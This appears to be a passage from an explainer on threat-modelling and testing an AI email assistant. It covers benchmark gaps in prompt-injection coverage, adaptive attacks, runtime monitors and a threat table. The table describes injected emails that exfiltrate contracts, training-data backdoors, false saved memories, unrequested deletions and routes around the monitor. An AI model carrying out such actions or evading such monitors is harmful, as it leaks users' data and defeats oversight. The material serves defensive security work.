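The six attack mechanisms in PIAtlas can be used to check what a benchmark covers. Damianakis and Psounis found that four benchmarks commonly used to evaluate defences for agents each contain only two to four of these mechanisms in meaningful numbers. None contains an attack that works by changing the situation, such as by claiming that the agent is in a simulation. AgentDojo's fixed attacks mostly imitate trusted formatting or pretend to come from the user.

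People who attacked the simulated email assistant used a different mix of methods. Imitation of trusted formatting appeared in 76% of their templates, compared with 35% in the public test sets, and social engineering in 67%, compared with 29%. The gap was even larger for obfuscation, as described earlier. A defence can therefore do well on a benchmark that underrepresents the methods attackers turn to when their first attempts fail.

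However, only about 2% of the distinct submissions in that competition achieved their goal, so the comparison shows what attackers tried rather than what worked. Obfuscation was also rare in the thirteen real incidents that Damianakis and Psounis examined, perhaps because those products had fewer filters to evade. Their proposal that every benchmark report its share of each mechanism is still good, because it takes little effort and makes the gaps visible.

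Adaptive attacks solve part of this problem, since the attacker can write text that no benchmark contains. But they don't fix a poor choice of tasks. If the attacker only looks for ways to make the assistant forward a contract, the test won't show that the assistant can also be made to delete the mailbox.

### Average attacks and the worst attack

An average over typical attacks helps a company estimate ordinary losses. Suppose the assistant receives 10,000 copied injections a year, and a new model lowers their success rate from 0.5% to 0.1%. The company can expect 10 incidents instead of 50, which is a good reason to switch models. Repeating the same test after every update is also an easy way to notice if security has got worse.

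The average is little help against a rival who wants one particular contract, because the rival can buy the same assistant, practise on it in private until an attack works, and then send a single email. Security here depends on the most successful attack the rival could find, and testing can only show that this attack is at least as good as the best one found so far. Nasr and colleagues write that all an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

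A worst-case test is still useful for decisions about access. If testers can extract a contract within a few days of adaptive testing, the assistant should not be able to send contracts without supervision. If the testers fail, the company has learned roughly what resources an attack requires, provided they report their hours and queries as well as their success rate. Nasr and colleagues deliberately ignored the resources required, arguing that a defence isn't secure if a day of rented computing can break it. That is a sensible standard for research, but a company can reasonably accept a weakness that takes a week of expert work to exploit if it is protecting restaurant bookings. If it is protecting merger documents, it should assume that somebody will do that work.

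### What can a proof add?

Testing covers only a sample of attacks, whereas a proof can cover all of them. Since text has no natural equivalent of the bound ε, researchers have moved from proving properties of the model to proving properties of the software around it. If a runtime monitor blocks every attachment addressed outside an approved list, a proof can cover every email that anyone could write.

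The guarantee holds only if its assumptions are true. Everything the assistant sends must pass through the monitor, which would not be the case if an image link could carry the contract out. The attacker must be unable to add an address to the list, and the software in use must match the version in the proof. The theorem must also rule out the harm the company cares about. The earlier result on relative security, for instance, covers leaks but not deleted mail. Damianakis and Psounis add that even the strongest guarantees of this kind leave the model as likely as before to confuse instructions with data, so an injected email could still make the assistant tell its user that a false invoice is genuine.

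A proof also gives testers better targets. They can try to get an address onto the approved list or send data around the monitor, instead of searching through every possible email. These are ordinary software tests, and a successful attack points to a specific fault that an engineer can fix.

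## How is a threat model for a real AI system built?

A threat model for the email assistant records decisions such as that leaked contracts matter and that a list of approved addresses should prevent leaks. Testers need those decisions before they can try to get an address onto the list. To build the threat model, an analyst traces how data moves through the assistant, works out who could interfere with it, and decides what to do about each kind of harm. In this example, the company rents its model from a developer and runs the rest of the software itself.

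### Tracing the data

Security engineers usually start with a data flow diagram, which shows the outside parties, the processes, the stores of data and the flows between them. When the user asks the assistant to answer the supplier's question about a delivery date, the data moves like this:

1. The user's request reaches the company's software.
2. The software builds the context from the request, the system prompt, the email thread and any saved notes about the user.
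3. It sends the context to the developer's servers, where the model runs.
4. The model's output comes back, and the software carries out any tool call in it, such as fetching the carrier's web page.
5. The software adds the page to the context and returns to step 3.
6. Once the reply is ready, the software sends it, writes a log and may save a new note.

In step 3, the user's private mail leaves the company, so the developer's security matters too. A note saved in step 6 comes back in step 2 of later sessions.

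Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* advises teams to describe the system as it really operates, not the simplified version in the design documents. Those documents might state that the user approves every message, although a setting added later lets users turn approval off.

Real diagrams are much larger. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied a small company's system that reads customers' emails and produces market reports. Its diagram had 10 processes, 7 data stores and 27 data flows. Only 3 of the processes used a language model.

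### Assets, boundaries and attackers

The assistant's assets include the mailbox, the ability to write in the user's name, and the company's money and passwords. Microsoft adds users' trust and safety, and warns that teams often under-protect abstract assets such as trust and correctness. The list should also include correspondents' secrets and the money of anyone the assistant could help defraud, although they never signed up for the product.

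The analyst can then list what the assistant must never do, such as permanently delete mail or send an attachment to an address the user hasn't approved. Ordinary software can enforce both limits.

The system has trust boundaries where strangers' emails and web pages enter, between one customer's data and another's, and between the company and the developer. The model's context has no trust boundaries inside it, so the next dependable one is where the software receives a tool call.

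The analyst next identifies the attackers and what access they have. The four attacker capabilities in the NIST taxonomy are a useful guide. The assistant's potential attackers include strangers who send email, customers, website operators and people who poison training data. The analyst should also consider harm that involves no attacker, such as a user acting on a wrong answer.

### Writing and ranking the threats

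An entry in a threat model is more useful to an engineer if it states who does what, through which path and with what harm, rather than just naming a risk such as "prompt injection". For example, a stranger hides an instruction in an email, the assistant reads it while summarising the inbox, and the assistant sends the stranger a contract. From this description, an engineer can see that the company could prevent the harm by controlling where the assistant sends attachments, even though it can't stop strangers from sending emails.

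Analysts have traditionally ranked threats by multiplying impact by likelihood. Suppose the assistant gives 1,000 wrong delivery dates a year, each costing the company £50. Suppose there is also a 1% chance each year of a leak of all customers' mail, which would cost £5 million. Both threats have an expected cost of £50,000 a year, but the company could treat the wrong dates as a running cost, while a leak might put it out of business.

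Microsoft prioritises threats by impact and uses likelihood to choose the response. Frequent failures need automatic controls, while people can handle rare, severe ones. Microsoft also warns that an event with a one-in-a-million chance per interaction can happen thousands of times a day in a global product. Its rule is better than multiplying likelihood by impact, but it doesn't show how to order several severe threats. An imaginative team can always think of another catastrophe, so it still has to use likelihood to set some priorities.

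The table uses the government standard's three levels of impact, but the ratings are invented. The accuracy test in the last column compares the assistant's answers to ordinary requests with the correct answers.

| Threat | Impact | Controls, and who applies them | Risk that remains | Would an accuracy test catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Injection:** a stranger emails a hidden instruction, and the assistant sends them a contract | High | Company: a runtime monitor allows attachments only to addresses the user has approved | The attacker has taken over an approved address | No |
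| **Other customers' mail:** a customer asks for someone else's mail, and the software fetches it | High | Company: every search uses the customer's own permissions | A bug in the permission check | No |
| **Poisoning:** someone plants a backdoor through the training data, and an email with the trigger makes the assistant send files out | High | Developer: screens training data. Company: the same monitor | False summaries, which need no tool call | Only if the test includes the trigger |
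| **Misuse:** a customer uses the assistant to send companies false payment requests | High | Company: limits how many strangers a new account can write to. Developer: trains the model to refuse. Banks: close the gang's accounts | The gang opens many accounts with the company | No |
| **False memory:** a stranger's email makes the assistant save a false bank account number, which it later gives the user | Moderate | Company: marks notes based on email as untrusted. User: reviews them | The user never looks at the notes | No |
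| **Model error:** the assistant misreads the carrier's page and promises the wrong date | Moderate | Developer: improves the model. Company: shows the source beside the draft. User: checks it | The user trusts a fluent answer | Yes |
| **Unrequested action:** the assistant sends or deletes mail that nobody asked it to | Moderate | Company: the monitor, and a 30-day store of deleted mail | Text sent to an approved address can't be recalled | Only if the test checks actions too |
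| **Extraction from the weights:** a user gets the model to reveal a stranger's phone number from its training data | Moderate | Developer: removes repeated text from the training data. Company: flags phone numbers that appear nowhere in the context | Private facts that no filter recognises | No |
| **Extraction from the context:** a competitor opens an account and obtains the system prompt | Low | Company: keeps passwords out of the prompt | The competitor reads the instructions | No |
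| **Excess cost:** a stranger's email keeps the assistant working for 50 steps | Low | Company: limits steps per task and spending per sender | Many senders together use up the user's allowance | No |

An accuracy test would reliably catch only the model error, and measuring robust accuracy on slightly altered emails would add little.

The monitor appears in three rows, so the company should test it first: a single flaw would expose all three.

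For the fourth column, a named person at the company must accept each risk, often on someone else's behalf. For example, if the contract leaks, it exposes the confidential prices of a supplier who was not asked to accept that risk.

### Who can act on each threat?

The company can do something about every row of the table, but it depends mostly on the developer to deal with data memorized in the weights. Users can check drafts and notes, and the supplier can do almost nothing.

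ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, divides the work by role. Developers create or adapt a model or system, system operators deploy it, data custodians control how data may be used, and end-users use it. One organisation can hold several roles. The company is a system operator, and also a developer because it built the assistant around the model.

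If developers can't resolve a threat, the standard requires them to tell system operators, who must tell end-users. Telling operators is very useful for prompt injection, because the developer can measure how often its model follows planted instructions, and the operator needs that figure to decide what the assistant may do. Telling users that the assistant may follow strangers' instructions helps less, because they can only watch it closely or disconnect the mailbox.

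ETSI offers even less to companies that receive false payment requests. It has a category for "affected entities", but the only provision about them recommends supporting them during and after an incident.

### The same analysis from two other positions

If a developer publishes its model's weights, its threat model no longer includes weight theft or excess computing costs, because the weights are public and users pay for their own computing. The main assets are the safety of people whom the model could help someone harm, the privacy of people in the training data, and the integrity of the published files. The attackers include anyone who can download the model and train away its refusals, and anyone who passes off a tampered copy as the original.

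A developer that releases its model's weights openly has to apply nearly all its controls before release. It can filter the training data, test what the model can do after hostile fine-tuning, and withhold the weights if the result is too dangerous. It can also publish checksums, which ETSI requires for model components supplied to others. After release, it can offer a corrected version but can't make anyone use it, and it can't stop misuse by closing user accounts. It can train the model to resist prompt injections, but only the companies that deploy the model can monitor its tool use.

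A frontier developer that sells access to its model has much more that attackers could steal, including the weights, the training methods and its customers' data. Potential attackers include competitors that distil the model, fraudsters with stolen API keys, foreign intelligence services and the developer's own staff. After the July 2026 break-in, the list should also include AI agents running in the developer's own tests.

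The developer also has more controls, since it can limit requests, check identities, close accounts and update the model for everyone at once. But it sees only the requests, so it may never find out if the email assistant's company gives the model a dangerous tool or a login that opens every mailbox.

Resale is another threat to this developer. In earlier Microsoft guidance, *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) asked reviewers whether an outside company could build a façade around a model and use it to cause harm. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of something very similar, passing customers' requests to Claude.

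### Choosing a tool for the analysis

STRIDE, a method from Microsoft, is the usual starting point. Its name stands for six kinds of threat: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action when no record proves it), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining powers one shouldn't have). The analyst checks which of these apply to each part of the data flow diagram. Injection fits elevation of privilege, because a stranger gets to use the user's permissions. The fraudster, who uses a genuine account, fits none of the six well.

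Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cite earlier research in which STRIDE was slow and still led analysts to miss threats. According to *ThreMoLIA* (2025), common threat-modelling software also needs manual work and isn't adapted to language models.

MITRE ATLAS, maintained by the US research organisation MITRE, is a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, grouped by the attacker's immediate aim. It also rates the evidence for each technique, for example by showing that one has worked in research (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that the catalogue now has monthly releases and that a project to expand its coverage of agents added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. When MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on the OpenClaw agent to the catalogue, it identified "chokepoint" techniques that attackers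 rely on, which are good places to put a control.

OWASP has two top-ten lists, one for language models and one for agents. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article by a security vendor, the first covers a model used as a component of an application and the second covers a model that acts. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) gives EchoLeak as an example of its first entry, "Agent Goal Hijack". Its other entries include poisoned memory, false messages between agents, and people who approve harmful actions because the agent explained them convincingly. A threat model for the email assistant needs both lists, but neither has an entry for the fraudster.

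| Tool | Organised by | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Six kinds of threat, checked against each part of a diagram | Misuse by genuine customers, wrong answers, and training that happened outside the diagram |
| Microsoft's current AI guidance | Steps for the team, starting with assets | Specific attacks the team has never heard of |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attackers' aims and techniques | Mistakes without an attacker, and how much each harm matters to a particular company |
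| OWASP list for language models | Ten ranked weaknesses of applications | Harm that customers do to outsiders, and whatever ranks eleventh |
| OWASP list for agents | Ten ways agents go wrong | The same misuse, and data memorized in the weights |
| ETSI's baseline | Thirteen principles in five phases, from design to disposal, with duties for each role | How to find the threats in a particular system |

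ETSI's clause on threat modelling gives data poisoning, model inversion (reconstructing training data from outputs) and membership inference as examples. Indirect prompt injection appears in the introduction but not in that clause, so an analyst who checked only those examples would miss the most obvious threat to the assistant.

Some methods adapt older approaches to generative AI. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tried three of them on the market report system. One applies STRIDE to AI assets, one starts from attacks on datasets, models and inputs, and one is partly automated and draws on catalogues such as ATLAS. The methods found different threats, and all gave limited help with supply chains and with human problems such as overreliance. The study covered one system at one company. It also scored the methods against an earlier OWASP list, so threats missing from that list did not count towards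 a method's score.

### Which attacks do practitioners face?

Surveys can correct an analyst's guesses about likelihood, but most count only what people noticed. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) is now mainly of historical interest. It reports a survey of 271 practitioners about what access outsiders had to their data and models. All six of the attacks most studied by researchers were possible against at least some of these systems, but researchers often assumed that attackers could alter more training data or send more queries than companies allowed. The survey deliberately left out people who worked only with products like ChatGPT, so it is of little use to the email assistant's company.

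Gartner (2025) surveyed 302 security leaders between March and May 2025 and found that 62% of organisations had faced a deepfake attack in the previous year. Attacks through an AI application's prompt had affected 32%, and attacks on AI application infrastructure had affected 29%.

IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026) covers 602 organisations that suffered data breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. More than 20% reported a breach aimed at AI models or applications. That share doesn't apply to companies in general, because the report covers only those that had suffered a breach. The most common causes were compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%), which suggests that analysts should look beyond the model. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues limited their analysis to the AI-assisted processes and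 the data flowing in and out of them, so they could miss such weaknesses.

Ordinary attacks remain common. *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26*, a summary of a UK government survey, reports that phishing affected 38% of businesses. Nearly a third were using, adopting or considering AI, but only 24% of these had security measures for its risks. The ten rows above cover only threats that involve the assistant, so they leave out password theft, which belongs in the same document, probably near the top.

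For its 2026 list, OWASP compared practitioners' opinions with 7,714 recorded incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The practitioners' vote made up three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents one-quarter. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. Misinformation, which includes confident wrong answers that lead to wrong actions, ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record.

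Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports OWASP's explanation that companies work hard to prevent injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. Invicti goes further and takes the low incident count as a sign that the defences are working, but the count would also be low if attackers preferred easier methods, victims never noticed, or databases recorded only the resulting leak. Injection still deserves its high rating for the email assistant because of what a successful attack could do. The incident record is a good reason to take model error more seriously than the voters did.

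### Do checklists give false assurance?

In a list of threats, the row "Prompt injection: filter installed" looks finished even if the filter stops nothing. Lists also go out of date. In 2019, Marshall and colleagues called data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning, and their list of attacks began with altered inputs to classifiers. A team that followed it carefully would have been poorly prepared for an email containing instructions aimed at an AI assistant.

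The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) has found that without a shared vocabulary, teams overlook risks or reduce security to a "checkbox exercise", so it recommends ATLAS. A list such as ATLAS can remind a team of a threat it forgot, but it can't show that a control works. Each row in the threat model therefore also needs a record of the attacks tried against the control and their results.

Logs can provide more evidence once the product is in use. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, so failed tool calls may reveal an attack early. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* suggests checking whether a company discovers misuse through its own monitoring or mainly through users' reports. If it learns of most misuse from users, the threat model has probably missed something.

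A company can also use the column for remaining risk as an excuse to launch. Microsoft correctly describes such risk as an expected property of AI systems, not an engineering failure, but that description makes the excuse easier to use. But in the same guidance, Microsoft says a company should rethink any feature it can't defend without unacceptable harm.

### When must the threat model change?

ETSI requires threat modelling to cover the risks of any new or updated setting, and recommends treating a major update as a new version that needs fresh security tests.

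If the company gives the assistant a new tool for paying invoices, the assistant can send the user's money to the false bank account number in its saved notes without the user ever seeing that number. The rating for that row rises from moderate to high, and the rule about attachments does not prevent the payment.

Suppose the assistant gains a new data source, a folder shared by a whole department. Anyone who can edit a file there can now influence their colleagues' assistants, and a filter on incoming email won't scan the text. nccdavid describes the same problem in a model that summarises forum threads, where one person's post can affect what other users receive.

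A more capable model will probably make fewer mistakes and may resist more prompt injections. It may also be more useful to the fraudster and better at finding ways around a barrier. If it can read images, a picture can contain injected instructions. ETSI requires developers to manage the risks of functions a product doesn't need, so the company could turn image reading off.

The developer may also update the rented model even if the company changes nothing. ETSI recommends that developers offer previews and fixed versions so customers can evaluate changes. The company can then stay on the version it tested, run its attacks against the new one, and update the table before switching.
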